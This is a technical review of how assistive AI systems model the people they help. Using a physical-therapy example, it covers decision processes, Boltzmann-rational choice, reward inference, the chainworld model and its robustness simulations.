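# Robustness of AI assistance to errors and drift in its model of the person

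## What an assistant must assume about the person it helps

An assistant that coaches people through an exercise programme, reminds them to take medicine or recommends a course of action has to predict how they will respond to its help. It therefore needs a human model, a mathematical description of how a person chooses actions. The model may be as crude as assuming that people follow advice. It may also include figures for how unpleasant a person finds an effort, how much good the effort does, and how heavily the person discounts future benefits. The assistant has to infer these figures from a short record of behaviour, and they may change while it is in use. Robustness here means that the help stays useful even when the model is wrong.

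### The patient's decision problem

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chances that an action moves the person from one state to another), rewards and a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applies it to tasks that require a long period of effort before they produce results. Its running example is physical therapy for an injured shoulder. The state is how far the shoulder has recovered, and each day the patient either does the exercises or skips them. Exercising advances the recovery with some probability, but it also carries a burden, the immediate unpleasantness of making an effort, which is modelled as a negative reward. The patient receives a reward at full recovery, and a further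 state represents having given up the programme.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, so a short-sighted person has a low one. Suppose that recovering from a shoulder injury is worth 10 to a patient, that it takes five exercise sessions which never fail, and that each session has a burden of 1. A patient who chooses optimally takes the action with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recovery is worth 5.9 today and the total burden of the sessions is 4.1, so the patient exercises. With a discount factor of 0.5, the recovery is worth 0.3 and the burden is 1.9, so the optimal choice is to skip the sessions, even though the patient wants a working shoulder.

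A patient with a discount factor of 0.9 and a burden of 2 also skips the exercises. Both patients behave the same way but need different help. More patience would get the first patient to exercise but not the second, because five sessions at a burden of 2 add up to 10 even before discounting, and the recovery is worth only 10. For the second patient, the exercises have to become less unpleasant.

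Real people choose less consistently than the optimal rule implies. The common remedy is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational: better actions are more likely, with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly value governs choice. If exercising is worth 1 more than skipping, the patient exercises with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. At β near zero the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the model by proving that the Boltzmann distribution follows from assuming only that the person is content with a good-enough expected reward.

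The rule can still give odd results, because it satisfies what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes as independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. If a patient values exercising and skipping equally, the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second exercise routine that is practically the same as the first raises the probability of exercising to two thirds, though nothing about the patient has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this artefact by merging equivalent actions before they apply the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to other models of noisy choice, such as random-utility models, in which the person picks the best option after random noise has changed each option's value. It also argues for richer accounts of human reasons.

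### How the person becomes part of the assistant's problem

The assistant has an MDP of its own. In the therapy example it can do nothing, raise the patient's discount factor for one step (with an exercise in vividly imagining the future, say) or lower the burden for one step (with a badge or a message). It earns a reward when the patient recovers, loses some when the patient gives up, and pays a small cost for each intervention. It cannot move the shoulder. It acts on the patient and the patient acts on the shoulder, so the assistant's transition probabilities are a product of the two, summed over what the patient might do:

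P(next state | state, help) = Σ P(action | state, help) × P(next state | state, action)

Suppose the patient exercises with probability 0.2 when left alone and 0.6 after a message, and a session brings progress half the time. The chance of progress is then 0.1 without the message and 0.3 with it. An assistant that assumes the patient exercises with probability 0.9 after a message will put the chance of progress at 0.45. Even if it understands shoulders perfectly, its error about the patient makes its forecast of the recovery too high by the same proportion.

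*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as "absorbed in the world" from the assistant's side, meaning that the assistant treats the user as part of its environment. Any standard method for solving a Markov decision process (MDP) can then be used. But those methods assume fixed transition probabilities. When the user's way of choosing changes, the probabilities change too, and the methods' guarantees no longer hold. Gori and colleagues add that good results can make the assistant look better than it is, because the user may have learned to work around poor help.

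A lack of data makes it hard to skip the human model and estimate the left-hand side of the equation directly. Online methods in robotics need thousands of interactions, while Nofshin and colleagues estimate that a coaching programme gets tens to hundreds. A human model with a few parameters makes up for the missing data with assumptions.

### Changing behaviour and inferring goals

Assistants use models of people for two purposes, and errors do different damage in each. One purpose is to help a person reach a goal they already have. In the therapy example, the patient wants the shoulder to heal, and the assistant uses the model to work out which intervention will get the exercises done and when to deliver it. Nofshin and colleagues restrict their method to this purpose, and the assistant must not change the person's long-term goal. A wrong model here leads to help that comes at the wrong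 time or addresses the wrong obstacle.

The other purpose is reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what a person wants from what they do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the prior probability of the goal times the probability of the action given the goal, which the human model supplies. A patient who skips the exercises may not care about the shoulder, or may care a great deal and find them painful. If the assistant's model has the wrong burden for the exercises, the assistant can infer a goal the patient does not have and then serve it. This is a real risk because the standard behavioural models are misspecified in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its successor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*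 (2024), also treats the separate problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can single out one set of parameters. In the example above, skipped exercises alone cannot show whether the patient is indifferent or in pain, even if the human model is perfectly correct.

Reward inference can go wrong even when the person makes no mistakes. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block must go at the side for the shape the person wants, but could equally well go at the side or the top for the other shape. The person places a block at the side. A robot that models the person as an expert working alone gives this move a probability of 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the other, so a prior belief b in the true goal rises to 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, and the robot completes the wrong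 shape. A more rational person would not have prevented this, because the error lies in the robot's assumption that people act as if nobody were watching.

Assistance games drop that assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines them as games in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns by watching and taking part. Because both receive the human's actual reward, the robot has reason to learn and the human has reason to teach. The paper proves that demonstrating a task in the most efficient way is not, in general, the best way to show a robot what one wants. The framework still needs a model of the human. In practice, designers usually fix one and compute the assistant's best response to it, as *AssistanceZero*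 (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does for an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### Four kinds of error

If a patient exercises on half of all days, independently from day to day, about one in six ten-day records will show three or fewer exercise days. An assistant that sees three exercise days in ten and puts the rate at 0.3 has made an estimation error, which is an error in a fitted parameter caused by too little data and corrected by a longer record.

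No amount of data can correct a misspecified model, because the error is in the model's form or in what it treats as fixed. For example, a model with a single discount factor is misspecified for anyone who discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Robots that modeled this person as already knowing the best option did worse than no assistance in almost every case. Robots that modeled the person as learning generally did better, even with the wrong learning rule, though one type of learner benefited only from a robot with exactly the right rule.

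Parameter noise is random variation around a fixed average. For example, the burden of exercising is higher on a day when the patient is in a bad mood and lower the next. Nofshin and colleagues simulate this by drawing a new value for the parameter at every step from an interval around the patient's mean. The average still describes the patient well overall, though not necessarily on any particular day.

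With drift, the average itself changes permanently, as when people tire of reminders. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) simulated a user whose willingness to accept suggestions decayed exponentially. The assistant, which could stay silent, saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most. After one bad week, an assistant can't easily tell whether it is seeing noise, in which case it should keep averaging over the whole record, or drift, in which case it should give the older part less weight.

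### Judging the assistant by its results

Researchers ultimately judge an assistant by its assistant policy, the rule it uses to decide when and how to help. They score the policy by the reward it collects or by its regret, the value lost compared with the best policy. They often compare it with the oracle policy, the best policy for an assistant that knows the person's true parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares with the best fixed pair of rules for human and assistant together, so regret also includes what the pair loses when the human signals badly.

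Neither measure tests how accurately the human model predicts. In the earlier patient example, a message raises the chance of progress from 0.1 to 0.3. If progress is worth 1 and sending the message carries a penalty of 0.15, the message is worth sending. An assistant that expects the chance to rise to 0.45 is badly wrong about the patient, but it still sends the message and so has no regret. If the message instead raises the chance only to 0.24 and the assistant expects 0.26, the forecast is nearly perfect, but the assistant sends a message whose benefit of 0.14 is smaller than the penalty. Nofshin and colleagues build their theory on this observation, counting two human models as equivalent if they lead to the same best assistant policy, however differently the simulated people behave.

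In a one-off decision like this, the loss from the near miss is small (0.01) because the two choices are almost equally good. A wrong input can also do little harm when an assistant plans over many steps. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), an assistant planned 600 steps with one wrong input, and the experimenters scored the resulting policy in the true model. A 50% error in the input where errors did the least harm reduced the policy's value by 1.5% of the optimum. The experiment used a single fixed problem with two features, and errors in other inputs did more harm.

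*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys work in which a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen from it. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar mismatch with models of people. They compared eight such models, trained an assistant with each, and tested every assistant with all eight as simulated partners. The model that best predicted real players imitated recorded games. Models that added planning to the imitation produced better assistants, although they predicted individual moves slightly less well. These models also built at a human pace. One finished 91% of a house in twenty minutes, compared with 95% for people and 71% for the model that only imitated.

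However, the two models that predicted players worst by far also produced the worst assistants. Both simply pursued the goal, one of them in a roughly Boltzmann-rational way, and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, when people had done 25%. The partners in this comparison were simulated, and three of them were the planning models themselves, which may have favoured assistants trained on that type. In a simulated trip-planning task in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), users also accepted more advice as the assistant's error about their preferences fell.

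### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Errors do more harm when early help commits a person to later steps that they cannot manage alone. Dieckow and Murena show this with an example involving two decisions. The user can first go left for a safe reward of 0.5 or go right to a second decision, where right gives +1 and left gives −1. The optimal plan is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and gets 0.5, but would choose at random at the second decision.

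An assistant that assumes its advice is always followed will recommend right both times. Let the user accept each piece of advice with probability a and otherwise fall back on habit. With probability 1 − a the user ignores the first suggestion and collects 0.5. With probability a the user arrives at the second fork, accepts again with probability a and earns 1, or else chooses at random, which is worth 0 on average. The expected return is

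(1 − a)/2 + a²

At a = 0.25 this comes to 0.4375, which is the lowest point of the curve and less than the user gets with no help. The advice helps only when a exceeds one half. Acceptance rates below one half do occur. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time.

The loss of 0.0625 is small only because the example is short. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who use the same mixture of advice and habit, prove that for any acceptance rate strictly between 0 and 1, such advice can leave people worse off than their old routine would have, by an arbitrarily large margin. In their construction, the advice leads into an unfamiliar state, where habit takes over and the person is stuck with a penalty in every later period.

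The solution is to include acceptance in the assistant's transition probabilities, so that the suggested action takes effect with probability a and the user's own habit does with probability 1 − a. An assistant that plans with the correct figures recommends the safe left turn whenever a is below one half, and Dieckow and Murena prove that the user of such an assistant never does worse than they would alone. But the assistant has to know both a and the user's habits. In their simulated navigation task, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated acceptance. In the two-fork example, underestimating it can do more harm. If the true rate is 0.75 and the assistant puts it at 0.4, it recommends the safe turn and the user earns 0.5 instead of 0.6875. This loss is three times the largest that overestimation can cause there, but it leaves the user no worse off than without the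 assistant.

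## Inferring effort cost, progress and patience: the chainworld model

The physical-therapy assistant can raise a patient's discount factor for a day or lower the burden of a session. It cannot observe whether a low discount factor or a high burden is keeping the patient from exercising, so it has to infer this from the record of exercised and skipped days. Nofshin and colleagues call their framework for such assistants Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning. They assume that patients plan perfectly and judge the odds of recovery correctly, so only their rewards and discount factor can lead them to act against their own goal.

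On a day with help, the patient plans the rest of the programme as if the new discount factor or burden were permanent, but the old value returns the next day. The assistant therefore has to help every day until the patient can go on alone. The framework leaves out that real interventions lose their effect with repetition and that people learn.

### A chain of progress

The chainworld is the small model of a person that the assistant uses in place of the real patient. It represents recovery as a line of states from s₀ to the goal, s_N, with one more state for having given up. The programme ends when the patient reaches the goal or gives up. A successful session moves the patient one state forward, and an unsuccessful one changes nothing. Skipping a session may move the patient one state back, lead to giving up, or change nothing. Eleven parameters describe a person, and the last column of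 the table gives the range in which Nofshin and colleagues search for each.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range searched |
|---|---|---|
| r_b | burden of a session | −1 to 0 |
| r_g | reward at the goal | 5 to 50 |
| r_d | reward of having given up, such as relief | 0 to 5 |
| r_ℓ | penalty for losing a step of progress | −5 to 0 |
| p_g | chance that a session brings progress | 0 to 1 |
| p_ℓ | chance that skipping loses a step | 0 to 1, with p_ℓ + p_d at most 1 |
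| p_d | chance that skipping leads to giving up | 0 to 1, with p_ℓ + p_d at most 1 |
| p_d0 | the same chance in the first state | 0 to 1 |
| γ | discount factor | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Δ_γ | rise in the discount factor from help | 0 to 1 |
| Δ_b | reduction in the burden from help | 0 to 1 |

The model is simple enough to give a formula for what pursuing the goal is worth. One step from the goal, a session costs the burden today. Tomorrow the patient is at the goal with probability p_g and otherwise in the same place, facing the same prospect. The value V therefore satisfies

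V = r_b + γ[p_g r_g + (1 − p_g)V]

Solving this for V, and then repeating the argument backwards along the chain, gives the value at d steps from the goal:

V(d) = r_g q^d + r_b (1 − q^d)/(1 − γ), where q = γp_g / (1 − γ(1 − p_g))

The quantity q is the discount for one step of progress, while γ is the discount for one day. If every session succeeds, a step takes one day and q equals γ. If sessions often fail, a step takes longer and q is smaller. The first term of V(d) is the discounted goal reward, and the second is the burden of all the sessions on the way to the goal.

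Suppose a patient has a discount factor of 0.9, a burden of −1 and a goal reward of 10, and abstaining is worth 0. If every session brings progress, V(d) is positive up to six steps from the goal. If only half the sessions bring progress, q falls to 0.82 and the patient exercises only within three steps of the goal. An assistant that sees this patient skipping sessions at four steps could easily attribute it to impatience or discomfort instead of slow progress.

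A similar formula gives the value of always skipping. It combines the discounted reward of giving up with the penalties for progress lost along the way. The patient follows whichever of the two plans has the higher value.

### Fitting the chain to one patient

The assistant observes the patient's state and actions, so it can estimate some parameters almost by counting. If 14 of 20 sessions brought progress, p_g is probably near 0.7. But it can infer burden and the discount factor only from the patient's choices, which depend on both together.

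Nofshin and colleagues fit all the parameters at once by random search. The assistant draws many candidate people at random from the ranges in the table. For each candidate, it computes how likely that person would have been to exercise or not, as recorded, on each day, given the state and any help received, and multiplies this by the chance of the movement that followed. The product over all the days is the candidate's likelihood. The assistant keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood and solves its own decision problem as if that candidate were the patient.

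Each candidate's predicted choices include some Boltzmann noise, and the assistant also draws the noise level at random. Without noise, a candidate's likelihood would fall to zero if the person departed from its predictions on a single day, and after a few weeks there might be no candidates left.

### Where help works

Suppose again that abstaining is worth 0. Rearranging the value formula shows that the patient exercises when

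q^d > |r_b| / (|r_b| + (1 − γ)r_g)

The left-hand side shrinks as the distance d grows, while the right-hand side does not depend on d. There is therefore a single threshold, and the patient exercises when d is below it and skips when d is above it. There is still a single threshold when abstaining has a value of its own, because abstaining becomes less attractive as the patient advances. The patient has more progress to lose, and in the model giving up is at least as likely in the first state as in any other.

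Help works by moving the threshold far enough from the goal that the patient is on the near side of it and exercises. The best assistant policy therefore has three windows, any of which can be empty. Far from the goal, no available help gets the patient to exercise, so the assistant does nothing. Closer in, the patient exercises only with help, so the assistant intervenes. Near the goal, the patient exercises without help, so the assistant again does nothing.

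Nofshin and colleagues prove that every chainworld leads to a policy of this form. In the two outer windows, an intervention takes effort and changes nothing, so dropping it always improves the policy. In the middle window, skipping the help on any day leaves the patient stuck there. The assistant therefore either helps at every step until the patient can go on alone, or does not help and lets the patient quit. The second choice can be right when helping takes a lot of effort and the goal is far away, which makes the middle window start later. If both kinds of help work in a state, the assistant uses the one that takes less effort.

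The windows differ greatly between people. Nofshin and colleagues compare two patients who both have a discount factor of 0.1, on a chain with five states before the goal. For the patient with a burden of −2, the best policy raises the discount factor in the last state before the goal and does nothing elsewhere. For the patient with a burden of −0.3, the best policy lowers the burden in the first two states, can use either kind of help in the next two, and does nothing in the last.

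### When a wrong model still gives the right help

Nofshin and colleagues judge human models by a standard they call AI equivalence, which two models meet if they lead to the same best assistant policy. Equivalent models may have different rewards and transition probabilities, and even different states, provided that a rule translates one set of states into the other.

This standard is tolerant because, once the assistant's own rewards are fixed, the policy depends on only three facts about a chainworld patient: where the threshold lies without help, with a higher discount factor, and with a lower burden. Each threshold is a position on a short chain, so an error in a parameter does not change the policy as long as all three positions stay the same.

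Nofshin and colleagues also prove the converse of the three-window theorem. If the best policy for a human model has three windows, however complicated the model, some chainworld leads to the same policy. The proof constructs this chainworld by making progress certain, setting most other parameters to zero, and choosing the rest so that the thresholds fall in the required places. Several more realistic kinds of patient are therefore equivalent to a chainworld.

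In a monotonic chainworld, the advantage of pursuing the goal over abstaining grows as the goal gets nearer. This would be true of patients who become less likely to quit as they recover, and it matches the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, that motivation rises with proximity to a goal. The numbers differ from those of the plain chainworld, but each kind of help still has one threshold, so the same proof applies.

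Progress worlds have many dimensions. A patient's state might combine the strength of the joint with the ability to do daily tasks. A single chain can replace these dimensions if any two states at the same distance from the goal are also at the same distance from giving up. A rectangular grid with the goal in one corner and giving up in the opposite corner meets this condition. If the goal moves along an edge of the grid, two equally recovered patients can differ in how close they are to giving up, and a single chain can no longer represent both distances. Nofshin and colleagues assume that someone, such as a therapist, already knows how to translate the patient's state into a position on the chain.

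Multi-chain worlds add separate routes to quitting, such as pain or loss of motivation. The main equivalence proof covers routes that a patient completes in one step, such as a sudden re-injury. The chainworld can represent these routes with a single combined probability, p_d. For example, if pain and lost motivation each independently end the programme with probability 0.1 on a skipped day, p_d is 0.19. The proof does not cover discouragement that builds up over several weeks.

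Finally, in negative-effect worlds the help backfires, for instance because a message annoys the patient. The search ranges in the table contain no negative effects, but they do contain an effect of zero. That is enough, because the best policy is to give no help whether it is harmful or useless.

These results establish that a suitable chainworld exists, but they don't guarantee that the assistant will find it, because it chooses the candidate that best explains the patient's behaviour. Imagine a patient who enjoys the novelty of the first sessions, loses motivation in the middle of the programme and recovers it near the end. The best assistant helps only in the middle, which is a three-window policy, so an equivalent chainworld exists. But that chainworld describes someone who cannot be persuaded to exercise at the start. Because the patient did exercise then, this candidate looks very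 unlikely, and the assistant may well choose another that leads to worse help.

The theorem does not cover patients who need help at the start, manage alone for a while and then need help again, because they have no equivalent chainworld. The proofs also do not cover parameters that vary from day to day, which Nofshin and colleagues could test only by simulation.

### Two patients who behave alike

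Even when the chainworld model describes a patient correctly, the record may not be enough to identify the patient's parameters. Suppose two patients both have a goal reward of 10, every session brings progress, and abstaining is worth 0. Patient A has a discount factor of 0.5 and a burden of −1. Patient B has a discount factor of 0.9 and a burden of −3. Help raises the discount factor by 0.3 (the figure Nofshin and colleagues use in their simulations), up to a maximum of 1. Patient B reaches that maximum with help, so pursuing the goal is then worth 10 minus 3 for each session. The table shows the value of pursuing the goal, and a patient exercises when it is positive.

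| Steps from the goal | A alone | A with help | B alone | B with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 | −0.84 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 | −3.76 | −2.00 |
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 | −6.38 | −5.00 |

Without help, both patients exercise within two steps of the goal and skip everywhere else. Any record of their unaided behaviour, however long, is therefore equally likely under either set of parameters. A patient who chooses noisily reveals a little more, because their choices are less consistent where the two options are nearly equal, but the assistant then has to infer the noise level too.

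With help, A exercises from four steps away and B only from three. An assistant that mistakes B for A will therefore intervene at four steps, and B will skip the session anyway. Mistaking A for B is worse, because the assistant does nothing at four steps, where help would have worked, and A eventually quits. In the simulations by Nofshin and colleagues, the assistant loses 1 for each intervention and 50 when the patient gives up. Mistaking A for B is also harder to discover, because A skips sessions when left alone, just as B would. When the assistant mistakes B for A, B skips a session despite help, which does not fit the assistant's model.

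Confusing A with B does no harm at three steps, because the same help works for both. If the assistant could only lower the burden, the confusion would do no harm at any distance. Lowering the burden by 0.4, again the figure from the simulations, gets both patients to exercise from three steps away and no further, so A and B are equivalent for that assistant. Whether an error about the patient matters therefore depends partly on what the assistant can do.

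The effect of an error also depends on how close the patient is to a threshold. Suppose the assistant can only raise the discount factor and knows everything about A except the burden. Any estimate of the burden from 0.98 to 1.38 leads to the right policy. The assistant can therefore overestimate the burden by more than a third without harm, but if it underestimates by 3%, it expects success at five steps, where A narrowly refuses.

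The fitting step also cannot recover B's true parameters. Nofshin and colleagues search only burdens of up to a fifth of the goal reward, and B's burden is three tenths. For a patient like B, the assistant's model would be misspecified before the first day of data.

### What behaviour can reveal about a person

*Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) maps the behaviour of simulated people to find out how much an observer can learn from it. One axis of each map is the discount factor. The other is confidence, which here means how likely the person thinks an action is to have its intended result. The colour at each point shows what a person with those traits would do. People in the same region behave alike, so an observer who sees only their behaviour can identify the region but not the point.

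On the map of the chainworld, the boundary between persisting and disengaging runs from the bottom edge to the top. Moving along the discount axis crosses it, but moving along the confidence axis generally does not. Observers can therefore tell very impatient people from patient ones, but usually cannot tell confident people from unconfident ones. Ankile and colleagues found the same pattern in several other standard problems with a choice between a small nearby reward and a larger distant one. The pattern also held when they changed the length of the chain and the chances of disengaging. They suggest that an assistant with a new user in such a task should first try to change the user's discount factor, since this is more likely to affect what the user does.

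This advice is less useful for A and B. The maps hold the rewards fixed, so they cannot show an impatient person and a person with a heavy burden behaving identically. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) describes nearly the same ambiguity, between a person who discounts heavily and one who sees little reward in the goal. When abstaining is worth 0, burden and goal reward affect the patient's choices only through their ratio, so a small goal reward has the same effect as a large burden.

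Reward inference has this ambiguity too. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, note that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when the observer does not know the discount factor.

### Observing people in several environments

A second task can separate people who behave alike in the first, but the observer has to choose it with care. Suppose A and B take up another programme with the same burden per session but a goal worth 20. A now starts exercising when three steps away from the goal and B when four steps away, so a few days of observation at four steps would distinguish them. If the second goal is worth 5 instead, both start one step away and the observer can't tell them apart. Keeping the original goal but letting only half the sessions succeed also fails to distinguish them.

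Theoretical results support the general approach. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions can recover a person's rewards as fully as is theoretically possible, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. A therapist cannot choose how a shoulder heals, but software for learning a language can vary the task more freely. Nofshin reports an ongoing user study of the framework in language learning.

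The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Feedback from the first grid is enough to learn a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

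Several methods automate the choice of environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects the environment with the highest Bayesian regret, which is the expected loss from not knowing the person's true rewards. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) instead use information theory to generate environments that should be highly informative about the person. They report, from both theory and experiments, that their algorithm finds such environments efficiently and improves the learned rewards.

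Learning more about a person's rewards does not always let an assistant help them better. In the original programme, for example, an assistant that can only lower the burden by 0.4 gains nothing from learning whether its patient is A or B. For an assistant with a limited number of interactions, the useful environments are those that distinguish between candidates who need different help.

The assistant can also use its interventions as experiments. By raising the discount factor, it can see how the same person behaves with a longer planning horizon. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer in a similar setting can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts who plan over different horizons. Intervening three steps from the goal would not distinguish A from B, because both respond. At four steps, one attempt is enough if the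 assistant knows how strongly the intervention works. In the chainworld it has to infer that as well, so a skipped session might mean that the patient is B, or that the patient is A and the intervention had little effect.

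## Testing the chainworld model on people whose parameters change at every step

Nofshin and colleagues tested the chainworld in cases their equivalence proofs don't cover by simulating patients who each broke one of the model's assumptions. They compared an assistant that plans with the chainworld to assistants that use no human model, based on the reward each earned.

### The simulated patients

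Each experiment has 200 trials, each with one simulated person. Nofshin and colleagues draw the person's burden from the range −1 to −0.2, the goal reward from 5 to 15, and the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99. On a skipped day, the probability that the person gives up is 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability that they lose a step of progress is at most 0.4. In the chainworld experiments, every session brings progress, and help has the same effect on everyone (0.3 on the discount factor or 0.4 on the burden). The assistant has to infer these constants too.

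Each person makes 15 attempts at the programme, called episodes, and the assistant carries over what it has learned from one to the next. The assistant earns 1 when the person reaches the goal and loses 50 when the person gives up. On every other step, it loses 1 if it intervenes and 0.5 if it does not.

With these figures, an assistant that helps every day on a five-step chain and gets the person to the goal scores about −4. If the person reaches the goal without help, the score is about −1.5, and if the person gives up, it falls below −50. An average near −5 therefore means that almost everyone reached the goal, while −15 means that about one in four people gave up and −35 that about two in three did.

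Of the five baselines, one chooses its interventions at random, one always raises the discount factor, and one always lowers the burden. The other two learn. The model-free baseline uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each intervention in each state directly from the rewards received. The model-based baseline estimates the transition probabilities of the assistant's own decision problem from the record, then plans as if the estimates were exact.

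When the simulated people are chainworld patients, the chainworld assistant matches the oracle policy in fewer episodes than any baseline. The model-free baseline needs at least 100 episodes to do better than random. The model-based baseline does worse as the task grows, because it has to learn separately what happens after each kind of help in each state. On a grid of 40 positions, with 160 assistant states and three possible actions, it has to learn 480 sets of probabilities, while the chainworld still has eleven parameters.

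For the robustness tests, Nofshin and colleagues compare the rewards earned in the sixth episode. This early comparison suits a short coaching programme, but the two learning baselines have hardly begun to learn by then, and the other three don't learn at all. None of the five baselines models the person, so the tests can show that the chainworld is better than no human model, but not that it is better than a different one. Someone who has abandoned physical therapy may also not come back for the five more attempts needed to reach a sixth episode.

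### Breaking one assumption at a time

In nine of the twelve tests, the person is a chainworld patient with parameter noise. At every step the simulation redraws one parameter x from a uniform distribution around the person's mean x̄:

x ~ Uniform(x̄ − εc, x̄ + εc)

The error level ε is 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The constant c is 5 for all rewards and 1 for the discount factor and the probabilities. A reward can therefore be off by up to 0.5 under low noise and 2.5 under high noise, and a probability or discount factor by up to 0.1 under low noise and 0.5 under high noise.

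A tenth test uses Boltzmann-rational people, with β = 20 for low noise and β = 5 for high noise. If exercising is worth 0.5 more than skipping, such a person exercises almost always under low noise and 92% of the time under high noise.

The last two tests change the structure of the task. The person moves on a grid eight cells wide and five high, with the goal shifted one cell (low) or four cells (high) away from its corner. A chain can no longer represent both the distance to the goal and the distance to giving up, so Nofshin and colleagues test one version with the first distance correct and one with the second correct.

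The table gives the assistant's average reward in episode six. "Baseline" is the best of the five in each test.

| What departs from the model | Chainworld, low | Baseline, low | Chainworld, high | Baseline, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Goal reward | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| Penalty for lost progress | −5.97 | −14.78 | −11.01 | −15.43 |
| Reward of having given up | −8.08 | −15.18 | −13.38 | −14.63 |
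| Discount factor | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
| Chance of progress | −5.82 | −15.24 | −19.38 | −17.85 |
| Chance of losing progress | −5.05 | −14.78 | −5.19 | −13.38 |
| Chance of giving up | −5.03 | −14.78 | −6.41 | −12.13 |
| Chance of giving up in the first state | −5.80 | −14.81 | −5.83 | −14.36 |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |
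| Wrong distance to giving up | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |

The 95% margins on these averages run from about 1.5 to 4.3 points, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

### Counting the wins

Nofshin and colleagues write that their method outperforms the baselines in 9 of the 12 tests at the low level, but by the averages in their table it is ahead in 10, all except burden and the wrong distance to the goal. The text and the table are the same in the proceedings version and the longer version with appendices.

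A misprinted margin may explain the difference. The two grid tests have the same baseline score, −15.62, but the table lists its margin as 3.15 in one row and 2.44 in the next. The chainworld's margin in the second row is also 2.44, which suggests a copying error. If the baseline's margin is 3.15 in both rows, the intervals in the test with the wrong distance to giving up barely overlap, and the number of tests with clearly separate intervals falls to 9.

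At the high noise level, the chainworld is ahead in 7 tests, but the intervals don't overlap in only 3 of them (the goal reward, the chance of losing progress, and the chance of giving up in the first state). For the discount factor, its lead shrinks from 8 points at low noise to half a point. The chainworld clearly loses one test, in which the chain has the wrong distance to the goal. Requiring intervals that don't overlap is a strict criterion, and the comparison already puts the chainworld at a disadvantage, because "best of five" picks the winning baseline after the results are known, while a designer would have to choose one beforehand.

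The chainworld assistant performs well at low noise, even though its model is simple. In eight of the nine noise tests it loses between 5 and 8 points, at most about half the loss of the best baseline. Its model cannot represent a parameter that changes daily, but small variations often leave the patient's thresholds unchanged.

The test of Boltzmann-rational choice is poor evidence about misspecification because the fitted model already includes noise. The assistant searches noise levels corresponding to β from about 3 to 100, so it can represent both kinds of patient in the test. Its score fell from −7.23 to −24.27, but inconsistent patients are harder to learn from and help, and the best baseline also lost 7 points.

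In these simulations, the chance of progress in each session is 1 before noise is added, so noise can only lower it. If the simulation treats values above 1 as 1, high noise lowers the average chance to 0.875. The patient's sessions are then both less reliable from day to day and less effective overall, and the test can't separate the two effects.

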